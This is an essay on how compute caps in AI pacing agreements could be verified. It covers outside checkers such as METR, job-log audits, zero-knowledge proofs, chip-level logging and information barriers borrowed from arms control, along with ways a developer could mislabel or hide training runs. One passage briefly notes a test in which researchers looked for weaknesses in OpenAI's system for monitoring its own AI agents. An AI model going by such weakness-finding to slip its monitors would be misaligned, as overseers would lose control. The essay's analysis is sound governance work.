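METR published a second report on the same day, listed in its *Updates* as a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. ETV Bharat reports that METR had read both a public and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR told readers that a company's public statement gave the wrong impression, and in which direction, without publishing the private material that showed it. This may be the most useful service a checker can provide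 for a coarse scheme.

The two reports also started an argument about whether Anthropic had crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the policy and her colleagues' work, the company already seemed to have crossed it. McCandlish said that Anthropic's forthcoming report would explain where it stood against the policy. So even with an outside party involved, it was not obvious who had the authority to announce that the threshold had been crossed. A compute limit is easier to define than "dramatic acceleration", but an agreement should still name the person or body that decides whether the limit has been exceeded.

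### What a compute checker would need

A checker confirming that B stayed within a compute limit needs one kind of evidence to show that the figure is correct and another to show that it includes every run.

*A chip inventory* shows how much computing B could have done. Suppose B has 600,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation they can perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations. B's accounts might read:

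| Use | True operations | Operations B declares |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 10 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Experiments | 0 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Serving customers | 10 × 10²⁶ | 10 × 10²⁶ |
| Total | 20 × 10²⁶ | 20 × 10²⁶ |

The declared total matches the inventory because B has labelled part of its training run "experiments". Comparing capacity with the total would catch B only if it had left the extra operations out of the total and the gap were larger than the error in the utilisation estimate. For a developer with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, an error of 5% of capacity over 100 days comes to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly as much as A's entire run.

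Raw job logs can expose the false label. They record which chips worked on each job, when it started and stopped, and which saved copy of the model it loaded. If "experiment 512" loaded a copy from the main run and saved a better one that B later sold, it was part of the main run. A summary table prepared by B would not show this. The checker also needs to choose which logs to read, ideally at random and at short notice, so that B can't alter only the ones it expects the checker to see.

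*The right to say that redactions matter* protects readers from a statement that is accurate but misleading. METR had this right in all three Anthropic cases with redactions. In the four-company report, for example, it stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. For compute, the checker should also be able to disclose any refusal to answer, because a developer that answered every question except those about one data centre has not shown that it kept the limit.

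*Independence* depends partly on money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million raised over six months, so it shouldn't need AI companies' fees. Its dependence on access is harder to remove. A developer that dislikes a verdict can decline to take part next time, and METR has acknowledged that needing good relationships affected how it ran the four-company project. If a pacing agreement required every member to give the checker access, and treated refusal as a breach, the checker would have less need to stay on good terms with developers.

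A checker that holds several developers' exact figures is also a good target for hackers. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents that METR disclosed in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The risk would be lower if the records stayed on the developer's premises and the checker took away only its conclusion.

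The attestation itself could be very short:

"Developer A completed no training run above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP this quarter under the agreed counting rules. We chose 40 job logs at random and compared them with the full chip inventory. The developer refused one request, but the refusal does not affect our conclusion."

As with threshold reports, the checker should publish on a fixed date whatever it finds.

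### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports Anthropic's 15 October announcement that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

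UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

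The new terms are much better for readers than those of the November report. McCandlish described that report as separate work that began well before the embedding.

| | 2025 sabotage review | November 2026 report on acceleration | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | unredacted report, selected internal evidence, interviews | internal data in many areas, about 15 interviews, a few requests refused | close to that of an employee |
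| What Anthropic can keep out of print | details it considers commercially sensitive or open to misuse | any non-public information | customer data, legally privileged information, certain details of model architecture |
| What METR can say about it | whether the redactions were justified and whether they mattered | whether there were any and whether findings depended on them | what kind of material is missing and whether METR agrees |

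Training compute isn't obviously in any of the categories that Anthropic can remove under the new terms. If METR found the exact figure during its work, it might be free to publish it, which would reveal more than coarse disclosure is meant to. Bank inspectors see a bank's positions but don't publish them. An embedded compute checker would need a similar rule that let it read everything but publish only "below", "above" or "unable to tell", with its reasons for being unable to tell.

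It is less clear whether METR could do this job now. Its brief covers risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic's announcement did not promise an audit of compute. Outsiders have had narrower assignments at OpenAI. In a test whose results METR published in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Six people at one company also can't check whether all five members of a pact are keeping to it. Until the other members admit checkers on similar terms, only the most open developer bears the risk of disclosure.

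### Proving that a hidden number is below the limit

Mathematics can replace some of the trust in a checker. A zero-knowledge proof that A's secret figure is below the limit needs a cryptographic commitment that allows sums on sealed numbers, so that anyone who subtracts a sealed 34 from a public 50 gets a sealed 16 without being able to read it. In units of 10²⁵ FLOP, with A's figure at 34 and the limit at 50, it works like this:

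1. A publishes its sealed 34.
2. Anyone can subtract it from 50 to get the sealed difference, which is 16.
3. A writes 16 as six binary digits, 010000, and publishes each digit sealed.
4. A proves that each sealed digit is either 0 or 1, without showing which. It does this by answering random challenges that it could pass with any other value only by an absurdly lucky guess.
5. Anyone can multiply the sealed digits by 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up the results, and check that the answer matches the sealed difference.

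Six binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 63, so a successful check means that the difference isn't negative and A's figure is at most 50. (A can prove in the same way that its figure isn't below zero.) If B sealed its true figure of 100, the difference would be −50, which is outside that range, so the proof would fail.

B could still seal a false figure of 40 and pass the check, and a valid proof about one run doesn't show whether B has left out another.

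Researchers have tried to rule out false figures by proving that the training took place as described. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. A's model might have 750 billion parameters and take many thousands of steps. Proving would have to become vastly faster before a developer could prove a frontier run this way. Even then, B could run a larger one elsewhere without proving anything about it.

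### Letting the chips keep the records

B can choose which number to seal, so one solution is to have the hardware supply it. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023; Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model) sets out the best-known plan, which has three parts.

Software built into each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. The weights are the model's parameters, and a fingerprint is a short code calculated from them that doesn't reveal them. Developers would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and saved copies of the model. An inspector would read the logs of a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a transcript. To check that a transcript is real, the inspector would repeat small parts of the training and see whether each led from one saved copy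 to the next. Somebody would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that developers couldn't secretly build up a large stock.

The sample can be surprisingly small. B's run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 290,000 H100-class chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation. If B owned 1.74 million, roughly 17% of its chips would have taken part. The chance that a random sample misses all of them is:

(1 − share of chips used) ^ (number of chips sampled)

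If the inspector samples 25 chips, the chance of finding no trace of the run is 0.83²⁵, or about 1%. This assumes that every chip in the run kept a usable fingerprint and that the inspector could draw from all 1.74 million chips. If B did the training in a data centre missing from the register, the inspector could sample every registered chip and find nothing.

Transcripts also contain the training data and methods that developers most want to protect, so the inspector would have to repeat the training on computers that both sides trust, and take nothing away. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops the checking step further, with methods for testing whether a stated set of data produced a given model.

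A simpler log would only count operations. Each chip would sign its count with a secret key built into the hardware, and A could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the signed counts for a run add up to less than the limit. A could no longer make up the total. The count wouldn't show what the operations were for, so B could still file training under "experiments", and somebody would have to check that the owner hadn't tampered with chips in its own building. Chip logs would therefore make an inspector's work quicker and less intrusive, but I doubt they could replace the inspector.

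### Red and green lights

Verifying nuclear disarmament poses a very similar problem. Inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead component. They could do so by measuring its radiation, but the detailed measurements would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a solution known as an information barrier. Detectors measure the container, a computer inside a shielded cabinet compares the results with agreed thresholds, and the inspector sees only a red or green light for each question, such as whether the plutonium is weapons grade or whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum.

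An equivalent for compute would be an isolated computer that reads A's logs, applies the agreed counting rules, shows only "below" or "above", and then erases its memory, so even the checker would never learn the exact figure.

Both sides have to trust such a machine. The host fears that it secretly stores or transmits data, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to report a pass. The United Kingdom and Norway addressed this by designing an information barrier together. Another precaution is to build several identical machines and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

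The questions must be fixed, as well as the machine. If an inspector could change the threshold and ask again, each answer would halve the range of possible figures. Learning A's exact figure would give outsiders about 6.2 bits of information, so six or seven well-chosen questions would reveal it. The machine should accept only one threshold, the limit itself, and answer once per reporting period.

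The three parties never put their nuclear system into routine use, so it is a precedent for the design but not for its success. Its task was also easier, because the inspector wanted proof that the container held at least a certain amount of plutonium, and a host can't easily fake plutonium. A compute limit requires proof that a developer used no more than a certain amount. B can cheat by leaving out records, and even a machine that works correctly would then show "below".

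## Matching the design to the commitment

The promise discussed so far is a cap on the compute used in any single run. Developers might instead promise to give notice of large runs, to limit how fast their compute grows, or to stop large runs for a time. The checker would need to make a different statement for each promise, by a different deadline.

### A cap on any single run

The least revealing disclosure that could show a breach of a cap is a threshold report, with the threshold set at the cap and the report confirmed by a checker. If the other parties only want to punish a breach, they can wait until 30 days after training ends. If they want to prevent one, they need to hear before the run passes the cap, which Developer B's run did on day 50.

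The table compares five reports that Developer A could make on its 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute under a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leakage is what rivals would learn about A. Time to detection is how long after the start of training rivals would learn of a breach like Developer B's. B used 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days and released its model on day 220. All five reports are truthful, and the first three come out 30 days after training ends.

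| Design | Leakage | Compliance settled? | Time to detection | Culprit identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 6.2 bits | yes | 130 days | yes |
| Threshold report at the limit | 0.45 bits | yes | 130 days | yes |
| Half-decade range with an edge at the limit | 0.9 bits | yes | 130 days | yes |
| Exact figure, 30 days after release | none at first, then 6.2 bits | yes, but late | 250 days | yes |
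| Industry total | none by subtraction | no | never, if the others leave enough room | no |

The first three designs differ only in how much they leak, so A has little reason to offer more than a threshold report. The others might still ask for a range if they want a warning that A is nearing the limit. The industry total protects A and B equally well. Even B, after subtracting its own figure, learns only that A used at most 11 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and outsiders already estimate that A used less than 9 × 10²⁶.

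A checked "below" still leaves out compute that the counting rules exclude, and any data centre the checker doesn't know about.

### Advance notice of large runs

Suppose the parties promise 30 days' notice of any run that they expect to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. A party can keep this promise with one dated sentence that doesn't give the run's size. The checker detects a breach by later finding an unannounced run above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the parties also need a threshold report set at that size. The notice has to come before training starts because a fleet of 1.74 million H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days. A developer that waited until it reached that total would give almost no warning.

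The notice still reveals A's timetable. A could seal the notice in a cryptographic commitment, but then nobody would have been notified. As a better compromise, developers could notify the checker, who would publish only the number of large runs due to start in the coming quarter. If the checker announces three runs and later finds four, it can name the developer that did not give notice.

B could still get around the rules by calling a run an experiment, forecasting 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and letting it continue past that figure. The rules should therefore require a developer to stop a run and give new notice before it exceeds its forecast.

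### A limit on yearly growth

If each developer promises not to more than double its compute every year, it can report that no run this year used more than twice the compute of its largest run last year. The checker needs to see both figures but does not publish them. Developers should report within 30 days of the end of each run, because with annual reports a breach in January could stay hidden for a year. If the parties have promised only a joint growth rate, an industry total is enough.

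Outsiders would not see the size of the runs. A growth limit also preserves any initial gaps. If A's largest run is 3.4 times the size of E's and both double every year, E never catches up, which gives it a lasting reason to cheat or leave.

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes a stricter limit for all of humanity, under which training runs would grow by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.6) a year until 2050. The proposal leaves open how to measure growth so that people who favour different policies can support it. The parties to a pact would have to agree on a measure before a checker could verify compliance.

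### A temporary halt

A halt needs the fastest reports, because the same fleet of 1.74 million H100s could complete A's whole run in under six days. The checker would have to confirm at least once a week that no run above an agreed size was in progress. This reveals very little, since a truthful report that nothing is running gives outsiders only 0.15 bits of information if they are already 90% confident that A has stopped.

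Anthropic's recent delay is an example of a halt without such reports. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's S-1, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already mentioned one of more than a month.

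If Anthropic had published a sealed copy of its training schedule in the summer, it could now open the copy and prove that the schedule had contained the earlier date. That would be better than nothing, but a developer could also seal an early date that it never meant to keep.

Research can continue out of sight during a halt on large runs. Anthropic has continued smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports a model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Amodei is talking about the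 next model and Lifland about dangerous capabilities in general.

A wider halt that covered research would be harder to check. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is no expert, thinks the technical tools aren't ready. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

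### One scheme built from the parts

The parties to a cap could combine prompt assurance with a later release of the exact figure. For A's run, the scheme would work like this:

1. Before training starts, A gives the checker its expected total, its dates and the number of chips it will use. The checker publishes one sentence: A expects to stay below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Thirty days after training ends, the checker has compared a random sample of job logs with the chip inventory, and publishes "below", "above" or "unable to tell".
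3. On the same day, A publishes a cryptographic commitment to the exact figure. The checker reads the text behind it and confirms that it contains the figure that the logs support.
4. A year later, A opens the commitment and everyone sees 3.4 × 10²⁶.

If the checker can also draw logs during the run, it can compare them with the plan from step 1. Suppose B claims it will use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, which would take about 117,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, but its real run needs about 290,000. A checker that looked on day 20 would find a job two and a half times the planned size, 30 days before B passed the limit. B could instead declare all 290,000 chips and a run of 40 days, but a checker that looked on day 41 would find the run still going.

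Rivals learn 0.45 bits from the threshold report and the other 5.8 a year later, when the figure is less useful to them.

Even if the checker has already vouched for A, the last step lets outsiders check the checker's work by comparing the figure with A's chips, electricity use and benchmark scores. They would catch only large errors, but a checker who knows that the figure will be published has more reason to be careful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a similar idea from arms-control research, a "cryptographic escrow" for treaty declarations, which a country would file in sealed form and open step by step.

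The scheme would still miss a hidden data centre, and it works only if every member admits the checker.

### Signs of failure

A scheme can go wrong well before anyone reports "above". The parties, or the checker on their behalf, should watch for:

- *Figures that cluster just under the limit.* If compute figures were spread evenly on a log scale between 1 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only about one in 15 would fall above 4.5 × 10²⁶. A cluster there isn't proof of cheating, because a limit that really holds developers back will push them towards it. It does mean that small changes in accounting now decide who complies. Only the checker can see this pattern in the first year.
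- *Late changes to the counting rules.* A's project came to 3.4, 4.2 or 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under three different sets of rules. A member that asks for a change halfway through a run may be trying to rescue that run, so new rules should apply only to runs that start afterwards.
- *Members leaving shortly before a report is due.* A notice period longer than a typical run would oblige a departing member to report the run it had under way. With 100-day runs, 30 days' notice would be too short.
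- *Growth in the categories that don't count.* If A's "experiments" rise from a tenth of its compute to half while its official runs stay flat, training has probably moved.
- *More answers of "unable to tell".* One may be an honest problem with the records. Several in a row from the same developer should count as a breach.
- *Models that keep improving at the old rate* while every developer truthfully reports "below".

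In the last case, the reports may be accurate and the cap itself may be at fault.

### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap on training compute doesn't stop developers from using compute more efficiently. If efficiency triples each year, a run at a fixed cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP will achieve in a year what would take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and in two years what would take 4.5 × 10²⁷. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from twofold to sixfold, which puts the first-year figure between 1 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁷.

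A fixed cap on compute still slows the growth of effective compute. Without it, fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency would multiply effective compute by 15 in a year. For a developer already at the limit, the cap reduces that factor to three. But anyone who signed to keep models at roughly their current level would be disappointed within months.

Developers can also get more from the same number of operations by allocating them differently. In an essay written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. OpenAI later turned GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1, probably using less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The best version of o1 scored 77% on a hard science test where GPT-4o had scored 48%. The same extra compute would have achieved almost nothing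 in pretraining. A developer under a cap could therefore move part of its allowance from pretraining to reasoning training without changing its reports.

The essay still treats compute as useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written before most reasoning models existed, likewise defends thresholds as a first filter. These arguments offer only weak support for a pacing cap, because under a cap compute alone determines whether a run may go ahead.

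#### Caps that fall

The parties could lower the cap as efficiency rises. If efficiency triples each year, the cap would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one year and 0.6 × 10²⁶ after two to keep effective compute at 5 × 10²⁶. If they cut the cap to a third but efficiency had really grown sixfold, effective compute would double. If efficiency had only doubled, effective compute would fall by a third.

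The reports would stay simple, and no developer would have to disclose its efficiency. But they would reveal a little more, because "below" becomes more surprising as the cap falls. If outsiders still thought that A's next run was between 1 and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a report of "below 1.7 × 10²⁶" would give them 2.1 bits of information. A also couldn't repeat its 3.4 × 10²⁶ run, and would have to rely on better methods to avoid selling a weaker model.

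Another option is to set the cap very low at the start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four give a number for the largest permitted run: 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two. If efficiency triples every year, it takes more than six years to make up the difference between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. Two of the four would also limit computing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. At the higher limit, a run would need at least 58 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives inspectors time to find it.

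The lowest cap is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the cap low partly as a buffer against better algorithms, and would also restrict research on them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal, but inspectors could see the training data, subject to restrictions, so they would learn far more than a compute figure.

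#### Caps on effective compute

A cap on effective compute would account for efficiency directly, but someone would have to measure effective compute. A's benchmark scores match what the reference method would reach with 10²⁷ FLOP, give or take a factor of two. Under an effective cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, A could be anywhere from the limit to four times the limit, and nobody could tell where in that range it fell. At threefold annual growth, a factor of two equals nearly eight months of progress.

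Publishing both training compute and effective compute would reveal A's efficiency. A checker could avoid this by publishing only whether A was below the effective cap, but it would need A's unreleased benchmark scores, and perhaps details of its methods, to determine this. Growth limits would also be more restrictive if they applied to effective compute. Under a limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a developer whose efficiency tripled each year would have to cut its actual compute by almost half annually.

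#### Limits on perplexity or capability

The limits Pachocki proposes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* would automatically account for gains in pretraining efficiency, because better methods lower a model's loss. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better measure for pacing than compute alone, though he isn't sure it is the right one (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

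Developers can also measure loss during training, so they could stop before crossing a limit. Developers normally want a low loss, but a developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it is. If the shared test consisted of computer code, as OpenAI's does, a developer could do this by leaving most code out of pretraining and adding it later. Loss and training compute together reveal a developer's efficiency, so a scheme that uses both should publish only which side of each limit a model is on.

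A limit on capability is closest to what people worry about. The last of Amodei's five principles for US legislation would let authorities stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability level without matching safety and security. Lifland prefers limits on research compute, and expects decisions about blocking models to involve contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still immature. Capability tests also need an existing model, and someone outside the developer would learn how good it was before its release. Reporting only a pass or fail could keep the scores private.

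### What people proposed in 2026

Amodei's principles, as Mynavi News summarises them, do not include disclosing a compute figure. Four of them are risk assessments when training or internal use begins, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period. A checker could report with a yes or no whether a company had waited, which need not reveal much to rivals. However, Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the wait.

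The AI Futures Project wants companies to disclose how they divide their compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every form of pacing, even a waiting period, needs this disclosure because a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. He also warns that if developers delay only their large runs, better methods will accumulate unused, creating a "software overhang" that could produce a sudden jump when training resumes.

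*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which companies would log and classify every workload and publish each category's share of compute about every two weeks. They would also publish an estimate of the error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, randomly chosen from those the company says don't advance capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the result. In one example, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. Dean and Larsen worry most about work run on other companies' chips and capabilities research labeled as something else, both of which can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

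They think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. For a fleet of 1.74 million H100s, 6% of capacity over 100 days is about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than A's run. Audited shares could therefore show that a company had moved most of its compute out of research, but not that it had kept each run under a cap. Audited shares would also reveal to rivals how a company splits its chips between research and customers, which a threshold report would not.

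The group forecasts longer delays from limits on research than from waiting periods. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. In Lifland's model, a 60- to 90-day waiting period delays full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14-day period delays it by about two weeks. These estimates come from the people making the proposal and depend on uncertain models. The ranking of the policies is more believable than the exact delays, because a limit on research slows efficiency gains as well as training.

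The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more cautious about legal mandates. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish far more about the science of AI progress, but voluntarily, with mandates only for matters such as risk management and incidents. They consider commercial sensitivity manageable because most frontier developers probably know the industry-level metrics already. That is plausible for scaling trends, but it doesn't address A's worry about a figure its rivals don't have.

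The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July, would have developers send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers could report a compute figure through the same channel if Congress added one to the bill.

Six companies accepted an outside auditor in principle when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* criticises the one-page document for naming no auditors and setting no deadlines or penalties, and suggests that the signatories may be writing rules only large companies can afford to follow. A pacing agreement could supply these details, but the accord gives no party a way to insist on them.

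Anthropic has reportedly circulated a draft federal bill that could make matters worse. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the government could stop a training run only by proving to one court in Washington that there was an imminent risk, and that the order would lapse after 45 days, less than half the length of B's run. The bill would also bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Dean and Larsen want the first compute disclosures to go into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, so the bill could remove the requirement they hope to use.

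Better checking technology may take several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing rules it surveys all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying rules for AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort. One design would need special hardware inside the data centres and a separate facility that both sides trust to run the checks.
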